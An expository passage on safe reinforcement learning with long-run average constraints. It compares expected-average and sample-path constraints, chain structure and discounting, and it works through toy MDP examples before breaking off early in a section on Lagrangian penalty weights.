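# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints on long-run averages: feasibility and near-optimality along a single trajectory

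## What does it mean to constrain a long-run average?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep other quantities within limits, such as the energy it uses, the delay it causes, or the share of time it spends in some region. Many of these agents, like network controllers and patrol robots, run indefinitely, so their goals and limits usually take the form of long-run averages. A long-run average is the total over the first $T$ steps divided by $T$, in the limit as $T$ grows.

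*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a robot that patrols three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay put or go back to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time at $R_1$ and at least a third at $R_2$. Subject to that, it should spend as much time as possible at $R_0$.

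This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the agent's action in each state determines its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Here the states are the three places, and each move has a certain outcome. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is stationary if it depends only on the current state. The patrol robot needs only a stationary policy that tosses a fair coin in every place to choose between the two permitted moves. The robot then spends a third of its time in each place, and no policy can do better because the two requirements together take up two thirds of the time. A stationary policy needs this randomness. Without it, the robot always leaves $R_0$ in the same direction, so if it starts there, it never sees one of the two regions it has to watch.

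### The problem in symbols

Write $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, $r_0$ for the reward to maximise, and $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the other quantities that matter. A constrained MDP is the problem

$$\max_\pi\ \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_0(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m,$$

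where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expectation over all the runs that policy $\pi$ can produce. For the patrol robot, $r_i$ is 1 when the robot is at $R_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_1=c_2=1/3$. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is a share of time.

Those constraints keep an average at or above a threshold, but other problems require an average to stay at or below one. Djonin and Krishnamurthy, in *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Randomized Monotone Policies*, study a wireless transmitter that decides in each time slot how many bits to send. Its state is the quality of the channel, the number of bits waiting in its buffer and the incoming traffic. Sending $a$ bits from one antenna takes power proportional to $2^a-1$, and more on a poor channel, so the transmitter saves power by sending a little at a time and waiting for good conditions. But waiting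 fills the buffer and increases delay. The task is to minimise average power while keeping average delay at or below some $d$.

The constraint "average cost at most $d$" is a cost limit, and reversing the sign turns it into a requirement. For example, delay averages at most $d$ exactly when minus the delay averages at least $-d$. Shares of time can be translated more naturally, since spending at most 20% of the time inside a region is the same as spending at least 80% outside it. Some papers also subtract the threshold from the per-step quantity, so that every threshold becomes zero. These changes leave the problem the same, so two papers with opposite inequality signs may well be about the same problem.

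The limit that defines a long-run average may not exist. If the robot stays at $R_1$ for 10 steps, then at $R_2$ for 100, then at $R_1$ for 1,000 and so on, its share of time at $R_1$ swings up and down forever. The limit of the expected average always exists for stationary policies in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, but it may not exist for policies with memory, so one has to choose how to define the long-run average in that case.

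In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985), Beutler and Ross posed the problem in very nearly its present form, maximising an average reward subject to a hard limit on an average cost, over all policies that use only the past. They defined both averages pessimistically, counting the reward at the lowest value its average keeps returning to and the cost at the highest. Derman and Veinott had already given an algorithm, in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972), for minimising an average cost under linear constraints on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

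Beutler and Ross also proved what the best policy looks like when there is one cost limit and some policy can meet it. They assumed that under every simple policy, meaning a stationary policy without randomness, the agent can reach one particular state from everywhere. The best policy is then usually no more complicated than tossing a biased coin at each step to choose between two simple policies. One of these has an average cost below the limit and the other has one above it. The average cost changes continuously as the coin's bias runs from 0 to 1, so at some bias it equals the limit. Beutler and Ross warn against the quicker argument of interpolating between the two policies' long-run behaviour, which fails because the mixture visits the states in proportions of its own. The theorem does not cover the patrol robot, because the robot has two requirements and can settle for good in either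 of two places.

### Room to spare, and probability one

The main case of that theorem has another assumption: at least one simple policy must meet the limit "with something to spare". This is strict feasibility, which many papers call the Slater condition. For requirements it means that some policy $\pi^\dagger$ and some margin $C>0$ satisfy

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\dagger}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ \ge\ c_i + C\quad\text{for every } i.$$

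The patrol robot meets this condition. If it stays at $R_1$ or $R_2$ with probability 3/4 and otherwise leaves, it spends 40% of its time at each of them and 20% at $R_0$, which clears both thresholds by about 0.067. This policy is worse than the fair coin because it spends two fifths less time at $R_0$, but the condition only requires that such a policy exist. If both thresholds were raised to 1/2, no policy could clear both with a margin, because two shares of time cannot both exceed a half.

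The condition is mostly a formality, but many proofs use the margin to bound the penalty weights that an algorithm places on the constraints. Beutler and Ross note that when the lowest achievable average cost exactly equals the limit, which leaves no margin, their weighting method cannot handle some examples at all.

A statement holds "with probability one", or almost surely, if the runs that break it have total probability zero. The patrol robot with its fair coin could in principle toss "stay" for ever at $R_1$. The chance that it does so for the next ten steps is 1 in 1,024, for the next twenty about 1 in a million, and for ever zero. So the robot's share of time at $R_1$ tends to a third with probability one, even though there are conceivable runs on which it does not. This is a statement about a limit, and it does not bound how far the share may be from a third after a thousand steps.

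### Which states can the agent get back to?

Much of the theory depends on whether an agent can undo its moves. Under a stationary policy, the states form a Markov chain, and each state is either recurrent (if the agent is ever there, it keeps coming back) or transient (after some point it never returns). A recurrent class is a set of recurrent states that can all reach one another and that the agent never leaves once it enters. MDPs differ in how many recurrent classes a policy can create, and a robot in a house with two rooms, A and B, illustrates the differences.

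If the floor is so slippery that the robot switches rooms with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 at each step, whatever it tries, then it will keep visiting both rooms forever under every policy, and the MDP is ergodic.

Now suppose the floor is dry. In A the robot may stay or go to B, but from B it must return to A at once. Under a policy that stays in A, the robot never returns to B, while under a policy that moves, it keeps going back and forth. Either way there is a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. An MDP is unichain if this holds for every policy.

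If the robot can also stay in B, the MDP is no longer unichain, because the policy of always staying put has two recurrent classes, one per room. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) shows the same effect from adding a single self-loop. The robot can still walk between the rooms, so the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that all states can reach one another under some policy, except states that every policy eventually leaves for good. An entrance hall that the robot leaves on its first step and cannot re-enter would be one such exception.

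In the final example, the hall remains but the door between A and B is bricked up. The robot's first move now determines whether it stays in A or B forever. This MDP is multichain, meaning that some policy can end in one of several separate sets of states and stay there, and it is not weakly communicating.

Every ergodic MDP is unichain, and every unichain MDP is weakly communicating. The multichain class, as just defined, overlaps with the weakly communicating class, since the house with the open door belongs to both. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) also point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that many authors use "multichain" loosely for any MDP, so a theorem for "multichain MDPs" often applies to MDPs of any structure.

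Assuming the unichain property seems to limit a theorem quite a lot. When moves are certain, an MDP drawn with states as dots and moves as arrows is unichain only if no two loops are disjoint. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) uses this easy test to argue that the condition is too strict. Joining two unichain MDPs by an arrow in each direction usually produces an MDP that is not unichain. The patrol robot's MDP is weakly communicating but not unichain, because the robot can loop at $R_1$ or at $R_2$. The property can also fail outside toy problems. *A Bi-Objective Markov Decision Process Design approach to redundancy allocation* (2025) proves that a model of maintaining a system with spare components is always weakly communicating but, for some numbers of components, not unichain.

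Weakly communicating problems have an oddity of their own, which Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, show with two states. Staying in the first state earns one unit towards a requirement, staying in the second earns one unit of reward, and moving between them earns nothing. The requirement must average at least 1/2. A stationary policy has to keep switching at some fixed rate, and each switch wastes a step. If it leaves the first state with probability $\varepsilon$ and leaves the second at the rate that just meets the requirement, its average reward is

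$$\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

so 0.39 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.49 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The reward creeps up to 1/2 and never arrives, because at $\varepsilon=0$ a robot that starts in the first state is stuck there. No best stationary policy exists. A policy with memory does get there, by making each stay a little longer than the last, so that switches become ever rarer. This is one reason to measure near-optimality as a gap below the best feasible value, a number that always makes sense, instead of as closeness to a best policy.

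When damage can be permanent, the choice with the higher expected reward per trip can have the lower long-run average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes many people, and on average one trip in a hundred ends with someone wrecking the robot for good. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, at about 89 points against 80. But its long-run average is zero, because someone eventually destroys the robot and it earns nothing afterward, while the safe route averages 4 points per step.

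### Why not discount?

Most reinforcement learning summarizes an endless stream of rewards or costs with a discounted sum rather than a long-run average. The reward or cost at step $t$ gets weight $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the sum by $1-\gamma$ puts it on the same scale as an average. Discounted problems are mathematically easier, but limiting the discounted cost does not guarantee that the long-run average cost stays within the same limit.

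It need not. Suppose a policy costs nothing for 100 steps and 1 per step ever after. At $\gamma=0.9$ its normalised discounted cost is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=100}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\gamma^{100}\approx 0.00003,$$

while its long-run average cost is 1, the worst possible if costs lie between 0 and 1. Almost any discounted limit would wave this policy through. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, make the general point that discounted costs steer an algorithm towards policies that are "short-term safe but not long-term", and Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, cite them for the fact that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the same bound on the average.

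Discounting is right when money loses value over time or the process may stop at random, as Dewanto and Gallagher note. A discount factor of 0.9 is exactly correct for a machine that has a 10% chance of shutting down for good at every step, because it will almost never reach step 100. The risk of stopping does not justify discounting for an agent built to run without end.

Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 makes the normalised discounted cost of a fixed policy in an ergodic MDP tend to the long-run average, but no single $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for every problem. At $\gamma=0.99$, a policy can bring its normalised discounted cost below 0.01 by delaying its costs for 460 steps. The same problem affects reward in the delivery robot example. If the reward for each delivery arrives on the last step of the trip, the direct route at $\gamma=0.99$ is worth about 770 discounted points and the safe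 one about 350, and the safe route scores higher only at some $\gamma$ above 0.999.

Discounting also causes problems for algorithms. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for discounted problems, changes the policy in small steps and bounds how far each step can overshoot the limit. Agnihotri and colleagues show that the inequality behind this bound, which has $1-\gamma$ in its denominators, becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They derive a replacement for averages, and in simulated locomotion tasks their method beat the discounted one even when the latter used a large discount factor. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) had already derived a worst-case bound of this type for average costs, so the difficulty lies in the discounted analysis, not in averages themselves.

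A weakness of long-run averages is that they don't reflect costs confined to a finite stretch of time, because those costs don't affect the limit. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 per step for the first 100 steps (or the first million) and nothing afterwards has a long-run average cost of zero.

### Two questions

So far the averages in the constraints have been expectations over all possible runs, but an agent gets only one run. For example, a patrol robot could toss a coin once at $R_0$ to choose a region and then stay there forever. In expectation it spends half its time in each region, which is above the required third, but on every run it completely misses one of its two requirements. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own limit on expected cost, in a finite-horizon setting. On which runs does a limit hold? And if an agent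 must respect the limit with probability one on the run that actually happens, how much reward does it have to give up compared with the best feasible policy?

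## When does a limit on the expected average fail to bind a single run?

A limit on the expected average fails to bind a single run when runs that satisfy the limit can offset runs that violate it. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a file server on which each user has a 20% chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80% chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed of 416 kB per second is useful to an administrator who looks after thousands of users, but no single user gets that speed. The server would meet a requirement that the expected speed be at least 400 kB per second, even though about four in five users would get only 20. Likewise, an agent that runs only once may violate a limit that its policy satisfies in expectation.

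### The two constraints

Let $c(s,a)$ be the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $d$ be the limit, and write

$$\bar c_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)$$

for the average cost over the first $T$ steps of a run. This is a random number, since the same policy can produce many different runs. A policy $\pi$ meets the expected-average constraint if

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar c_T]\ \le\ d,$$

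and it meets the sample-path constraint if

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big(\limsup_{T\to\infty}\ \bar c_T\ \le\ d\Big)=1.$$

For costs, Beutler and Ross used the pessimistic reading, the limsup, which is the highest value that the average keeps returning to or coming arbitrarily close to. For a requirement, the pessimistic reading is the liminf, the lowest such value. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (Bahari Kordabad, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the choice matters. The cost is 0 for one step, 1 for the next two, 0 for four, 1 for eight, and so on in blocks that double in length. The average then swings between 1/3 and 2/3 forever. This run violates a cost limit of 0.5 on the limsup but satisfies the same limit on the liminf.

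Any policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected one. If costs are bounded, Fatou's lemma, a standard result on exchanging limits and expectations, gives

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar c_T]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\limsup_{T\to\infty}\bar c_T\Big]\ \le\ d.$$

The converse is false, as the doubling blocks show. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once. On heads it follows the pattern above, and on tails it follows the same pattern with the zeros and ones swapped. At every $T$ the two possible averages add up to 1, so the expected average is always exactly 0.5. But in both cases the run's average keeps rising back to 2/3, so the policy meets a limit of 0.5 on the expected average and breaks the same limit on the sample path with probability one.

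That trick requires averages that don't converge. Brázdil and colleagues rule it out by taking the limit on each run before taking the expectation. They point out that under policies with finite memory, the run's average converges with probability one, so the order makes no difference. The more serious failures happen even when every average converges.

### A gamble that the agent cannot undo

An agent in a hall must choose between a gamble and a safe room, C. The gamble leads with equal probability to room A or room B. Each step earns a reward of 1 in either room, at a cost of 0 in A and 1 in B. Room C gives a reward of 0.4 per step at a cost of 0.4. The agent can never leave the room it enters, and the cost limit is 0.5.

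The expected average cost of the gamble is $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=0.5$, so the expected-average constraint allows it and the agent earns 1 per step. But half of all runs end in B with an average cost of 1, twice the limit. The sample-path constraint rules out the gamble altogether, because an agent that gambles with probability $g$ breaks the limit on a share $g/2$ of its runs, and that share must be zero. Under this constraint, the agent's best option is to go to C and earn 0.4.

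Tightening the expected limit a little does not give the same protection. Gambling with probability $g$ has an expected average cost of $0.4+0.1g$, so at a limit of 0.45 the best policy still gambles half the time, and a quarter of the runs end in B. The bad runs disappear only when the limit is lowered to 0.4, the cost of the safe room. A designer who doesn't know the rooms cannot tell how much tightening is enough.

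The expected constraint is still the right one for some purposes. If one operator pays the costs of ten thousand such agents from a single budget, the budget needed depends on the average across agents. Other quantities only make sense as expectations. If an agent receives reward 1 per step forever after reaching a goal, and 0 if it never reaches it, its expected long-run average reward is the probability that it reaches the goal. Each run's average is either 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.9 has to apply to the expectation. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) formulates reaching a target region while avoiding obstacles as a constrained multichain average-reward problem.

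### Two rooms with an open door

The gamble is dangerous because it is irreversible. The second example has the same cost limit of 0.5, but the agent can always go back. Staying in room L gives reward 0 and cost 0, staying in room R gives reward 1 and cost 1, and moving between the rooms in either direction gives reward 0 and cost 1.

On every step the reward equals the cost, except that moves cost 1 and earn nothing. So on any run whose averages converge,

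$$\text{average reward}=\text{average cost}-\text{share of steps spent moving},$$

and no policy that respects the limit, in either sense, can earn more than 0.5.

The simplest way to earn an expected average reward of 0.5 is to toss a coin once to choose a room, then stay there. The expected average cost is also 0.5. But half the runs stay in R forever at a cost of 1, so the policy fails the sample-path constraint, as the gamble did.

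A stationary policy has to keep switching rooms and loses reward on every move, as in Yu, Baek and Lee's example. Say it leaves R with probability $q$ at each step and leaves L with probability $q/(1+2q)$. In the long run it crosses equally often in each direction, which puts it in R for a share $1/(2+2q)$ of the time. Adding the cost of the moves out of L gives an average cost of exactly 0.5, and the average reward is

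$$\frac{1-q}{2(1+q)}.$$

This is 0.409 at $q=0.1$ and 0.490 at $q=0.01$, and it never reaches 0.5.

Stays of growing length close the gap here too. In round $k$ the agent stays $k$ steps in L, crosses over, stays $k$ steps in R, and crosses back. After $n$ rounds the average cost and reward are

$$\frac{n+5}{2(n+3)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n+1}{2(n+3)},$$

so after 100 rounds, or 10,300 steps, they are about 0.510 and 0.490. Both tend to 0.5 on every run, since nothing here is random. The average cost is above the limit at the end of every round, which the sample-path constraint permits because it concerns only the limit as $T$ grows. The stays must not lengthen too fast, though. If each stay were twice as long as the last, the averages would swing between 1/3 and 2/3 like the doubling blocks, and the policy would break the limit.

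Brázdil and colleagues prove that this kind of unbounded memory can be necessary. Their example has two rooms. Staying in the first counts towards one average, staying in the second counts towards another, and moving counts towards neither. Both long-run averages must be at least 0.5. A policy with finite memory turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, and every run of that chain ends in a recurrent class. If the class covers both rooms, moves take up a positive share of the time, so the two averages add up to less than 1. If it covers only one room, the other room's average is zero. A finite-memory policy therefore meets both requirements with probability zero, while a policy that makes its stays longer and longer meets them on every run.

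### How much can a stationary policy achieve?

Stationary policies can still be nearly optimal under the sample-path constraint. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, considered a single cost limit in communicating MDPs, where the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. They proved that if any policy meets the constraint, there are stationary policies that meet it and earn arbitrarily close to the best feasible reward.

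A linear program shows why. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of all steps on which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The program is to maximise $\sum x(s,a)\,r_0(s,a)$ over nonnegative shares that add up to 1, subject to

$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{ for every } s',\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d,$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The equations mean that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. In the two-room example the solution is to spend half of all steps staying in L and half staying in R, with no moves. No stationary policy has those shares, since nothing connects the two loops. To connect them, blend the solution with a small amount of some other set of shares that uses every action and costs less than $d$ on average. The blend belongs to a stationary policy that travels everywhere, stays within the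 limit and loses only a little reward.

The blending needs a policy whose average cost is strictly below $d$. If $d$ is exactly the lowest achievable average cost, no such policy exists, but this does no harm when there is only one limit. Every loop the agent could combine then has an average cost of exactly $d$, so it can stay in the one with the highest average reward. This argument fails with two constraints. In the rooms with two requirements of 0.5, a feasible policy exists but no stationary policy is feasible. If the requirements drop to 0.49, strict feasibility holds and stationary policies work again. The general result of Brázdil and colleagues allows for such cases by letting the stationary policy miss each threshold by some small $\varepsilon$.

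They also show how to turn these approximate policies into an exact one. The agent follows a stationary policy with a small error for a while, then one with about half the error for much longer, and so on. Each phase must be long enough that the earlier phases and the next policy's settling-in time barely affect the running average. The probability that phase $i$ strays by more than $2^{-i}$ after settling in is at most $2^{-i}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many phases stray, with probability one. These phases can grow as fast as one likes, unlike the stays in the two-room example, because the policy in each phase already has nearly the right averages.

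The result for one cost limit extends to MDPs in which the agent can get trapped. In *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991), Ross and Varadarajan proved that whenever some policy meets the constraint, an $\varepsilon$-optimal stationary policy exists. Their proof splits the state space into a set of transient states and maximal recurrent classes, where the agent can stay and move between states. For each class, the linear program finds the best reward possible within the limit or shows that the limit can't be met there, in which case the class is forbidden. The agent then has to reach the classes with the best rewards with no chance of ending in a forbidden one. In the gamble, B is forbidden and half of all gambles end there, so only C is left.

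Under the expected constraint, by contrast, Ross and Varadarajan note that even nearly optimal stationary policies need not exist. Suppose the agent in the two-room example starts in L and cannot return there from R, a layout Brázdil and colleagues also use. A policy that tosses a coin once to decide whether to leave or stay for good has an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A stationary policy that leaves L with any positive probability eventually ends up in R at a cost of 1, which violates the constraint, and one that never leaves earns nothing. The best stationary policy therefore earns 0, while a policy that remembers one coin toss earns 0.5. Under the sample-path constraint, the best reward for any policy is 0, and a stationary policy achieves it. The stricter constraint therefore has simpler near-optimal policies but a lower reward.

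For expected averages in general, Brázdil and colleagues show that one bit of memory is enough if the agent may update it at random. The agent first travels, then switches at a random moment to a second mode in which it settles permanently. Their result corrected an earlier claim that randomised policies without memory could always get close.

### When do the two constraints coincide?

Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, put both constraints into one linear program, which makes the comparison easy. They divide the MDP into maximal end components, the largest sets of states and actions within which the agent can travel freely and which it never has to leave. Under any policy, almost every run eventually stays in one of them. In their program the shares $x(s,a)$ within a component $C$ add up to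 the probability that the run settles there. Written for a cost limit, the expected-average constraint is a single inequality,

$$\sum_{C}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ d,$$

whereas the sample-path constraint is one inequality for each component:

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\ \le\ d\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\quad\text{for every } C.$$

Summing the inequalities for the individual components gives the expected constraint. The expected constraint is weaker because it lets a component below the limit offset one above it. In the gamble, the inequality for room B is $x_B\le0.5\,x_B$, which forces $x_B=0$, so the probability of gambling must also be zero.

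If the MDP has only one maximal end component, as every weakly communicating MDP does, the two constraints are the same inequality, and the best feasible reward is the same under both. Brázdil and colleagues similarly prove that in strongly connected (communicating) MDPs, if some policy achieves a set of averages in expectation, some policy achieves them on almost every run.

The two constraints can allow the same best reward and still accept different policies, as the single coin toss between L and R shows. A stationary policy with one recurrent class meets both constraints or neither, because its average cost converges to the same number on almost every run. All stationary policies in a unichain MDP have this property, but policies with memory may not, even in an ergodic MDP. In the house with the slippery floor, the robot switches rooms with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever it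 tries. Suppose each step in B costs 1. A robot that always tries to be in B spends 90% of its time there, and one that always tries to be in A spends 10% of its time in B. If a coin toss on the first day decides which room the robot will always try to be in, the expected average cost is 0.5, but half the runs have an average cost of 0.9.

Some current learning theory uses such policies. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* cites a 2011 theorem by González-Hernández and Villarreal, which guarantees that a feasible problem with expected-average constraints has an optimal policy of this kind, a random choice among simple policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) gives an algorithm that returns a policy of the same kind, which draws a simple policy at the start of the run and follows it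 forever. In the paper's stronger guarantee, the returned policy meets its requirement exactly rather than to within $\varepsilon$, but only on average over the draw. The best mixture needs at most two simple policies, and when the requirement binds, typically one of them exceeds it and the other falls short.

In a unichain MDP, a stationary policy that randomises at every step, with suitable probabilities in each state, can reproduce the mixture's averages on almost every run. A multichain MDP may have no such policy, as in the gamble.

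### Limits that hold with probability 95%

A third option, between the two constraints, is to require that the limit hold on at least a share $p$ of runs. Brázdil and colleagues call this a satisfaction objective, and the sample-path constraint is the case $p=1$. If a policy that stays within a single end component can meet the thresholds with positive probability, another policy that stays there can meet them with probability one. The greatest achievable probability of meeting the thresholds is therefore the greatest probability of reaching a component where this is possible. This reduces the problem to linear programs and a reachability problem, and Brázdil and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given share and set of thresholds are achievable.

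They treat expectation and satisfaction separately. Chatterjee and colleagues impose both at once, so that an agent can maximise an expected average while keeping the risk on individual runs below a stated level. For the gamble, requiring the cost limit on a share $p$ of runs allows the agent to gamble with probability $2(1-p)$, up to a maximum of 1, and it earns

$$0.4+1.2\,(1-p)\quad\text{for } \tfrac12\le p\le1.$$

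At $p=0.95$ it earns 0.46, and at $p=0.9$ it earns 0.52. Each additional percentage point of certainty lowers the reward per step by 0.012, including the last one, from 99% to 100%. In other problems the last percentage point can be impossible to get, for instance if 1% of runs land in a bad component whatever the agent does.

Chatterjee and colleagues give more practical examples. An investor wants the highest expected profit subject to a 95% chance that the long-run average is not a loss. A vendor decides each year which customers to send a catalogue, and wants to maximise expected profit while almost surely keeping the mailing frequency below a limit $f$. A download service promises its premium customers 10 Mbps in expectation, at least 5 Mbps on 95% of connections and at least 8 Mbps on 80%.

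When each of several thresholds has its own percentage, the runs that satisfy one need not all satisfy the others. If two thresholds must each hold on 80% of runs, they need to hold together on only 60%, and the agent can use the remaining runs to favour one or the other. Filar, Krass and Ross studied such percentile constraints in 1995. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the 1995 paper solved the problem only for stationary policies, and wrote that such policies are not sufficient and that a general solution would be very useful. The linear program of Chatterjee and colleagues solves the general problem by giving each subset of the thresholds its own copy of the shares $x(s,a)$. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but exponential in the number of thresholds, since $n$ thresholds have $2^n$ subsets. When every percentage is 100%, the copies are unnecessary and the running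 time is polynomial in both.

### Does the plan still make sense halfway through?

Haviv (1996) also pointed out in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that, under an expected constraint in a multichain MDP, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. This principle, on which most methods for solving MDPs rely, states that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the agent has reached.

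*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces Haviv's example, in which the expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. With probability 1/2 the agent enters a chain of states where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ and chooses between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a chain that pays \$10 per step, and action $b$ to one that pays \$20 per step with 10% of the time in bad states. Planning from the start, the agent has to choose $a$, because $b$ would bring the expected share to $\tfrac12(0.2+0.1)=0.15$. But an agent that started at $y$ would choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. The agent that reaches $y$ from the original start therefore gives up \$10 per step because of bad states in a chain it now knows it will never enter.

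Chong and colleagues first defend the principle by proving that, under suitable conditions, the remaining plan is optimal for a changed problem, in which the limit at $y$ is whatever the other branches leave over. Here that is 5%, since $\tfrac12\cdot0.2+\tfrac12\cdot0.05=0.125$. They then show how strange these leftover limits can be. In their example, a person must be broke for at most 30% of the time in expectation, and has a tiny chance $\varepsilon$ of winning the lottery. Without a win, the careful choice leaves them broke 20% of the time. The leftover limit for a winner is then $0.2+0.1/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, this is 100.2, though a share of time cannot exceed 1. Under the optimal policy, winners squander everything, because winning is so unlikely that it hardly affects the expectation.

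The sample-path constraint rules out the squandering, and a policy that satisfies it from the start also satisfies it from every state the agent may reach. Haviv favoured it for this reason. But he acknowledged that it leaves no feasible policy in his own example, since half the runs enter the first chain whatever the agent does and spend 20% of their time in bad states. Chong and colleagues propose to put a separate limit on each chain and to drop the limit for chains whose entry the agent does not control. The agent at $y$ can then choose $b$, and the plan is consistent. Half the runs still exceed 12.5%, however, so the proposal fixes the decision rule but does not make those runs safer.

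*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) addresses the same problem for discounted costs. It requires that after every history the agent can reach, the expected cost of the remaining steps stay below a threshold set by the current state. For example, a robot that has just entered a narrow passage full of people must meet the threshold from that point on, even if its expected cost at deployment was low. The expectation still averages over possible futures, but only those that continue the current history. Stationary policies, which worked well under the sample-path constraint, have two drawbacks here. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best one is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, and that the best one can earn strictly less reward than a policy with memory. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm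 that comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds each threshold by at most a chosen $\delta$.

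## Why can fixed penalty weights fail to produce an acceptable policy?

Designers usually try to make an agent meet requirements by giving each one a weight, adding the weighted quantities to the main reward, and training the agent on the total as if there were no constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) describes tuning these weights by hand as slow and computationally intensive. For some problems, no choice of weights reliably leads to an acceptable policy, meaning one that is feasible and near-optimal.

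Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the long-run expected average of $r_i$ under policy $\pi$. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_0(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(c_i-V_i(\pi)\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

and the weights $\lambda_i$ are the multipliers. A shortfall of 0.1 on requirement $i$ lowers the Lagrangian by $0.1\lambda_i$, and a surplus of 0.1 raises it by as much. The Lagrangian is also the long-run average of a single weighted reward,

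$$r_\lambda=r_0-\sum_i\lambda_i\,(c_i-r_i),$$

so for fixed multipliers, maximising it is an ordinary MDP without constraints. The thresholds $c_i$ only add a constant here and have no effect on which policy is best.

The dual function $d(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the highest weighted reward that any policy can earn. For every $\lambda$, it is an upper bound on the best feasible value $P^*$, because a feasible policy has no shortfalls and its Lagrangian is therefore at least $V_0(\pi)$. The lowest of these bounds is the dual value $D^*$, the multiplier $\lambda^*$ that attains it is the optimal multiplier, and $D^*-P^*$ is the duality gap. The dual function is convex and has only one variable per constraint, so it is comparatively easy to minimise. If the gap is zero, it seems that a designer could solve the constrained problem by finding $\lambda^*$ and training an agent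 on $r_{\lambda^*}$.

### Weights for the patrol robot

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the patrol robot, which owes a third of its time to each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, to show that this does not work. Let $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ be its shares of time in the three places. Its average weighted reward is

$$x_0+\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2-\tfrac13(\lambda_1+\lambda_2),$$

so a step at $R_0$ is worth 1, a step at $R_1$ is worth $\lambda_1$ and a step at $R_2$ is worth $\lambda_2$. The robot can never stay at $R_0$ for two steps running, so $x_0$ is at most 1/2.

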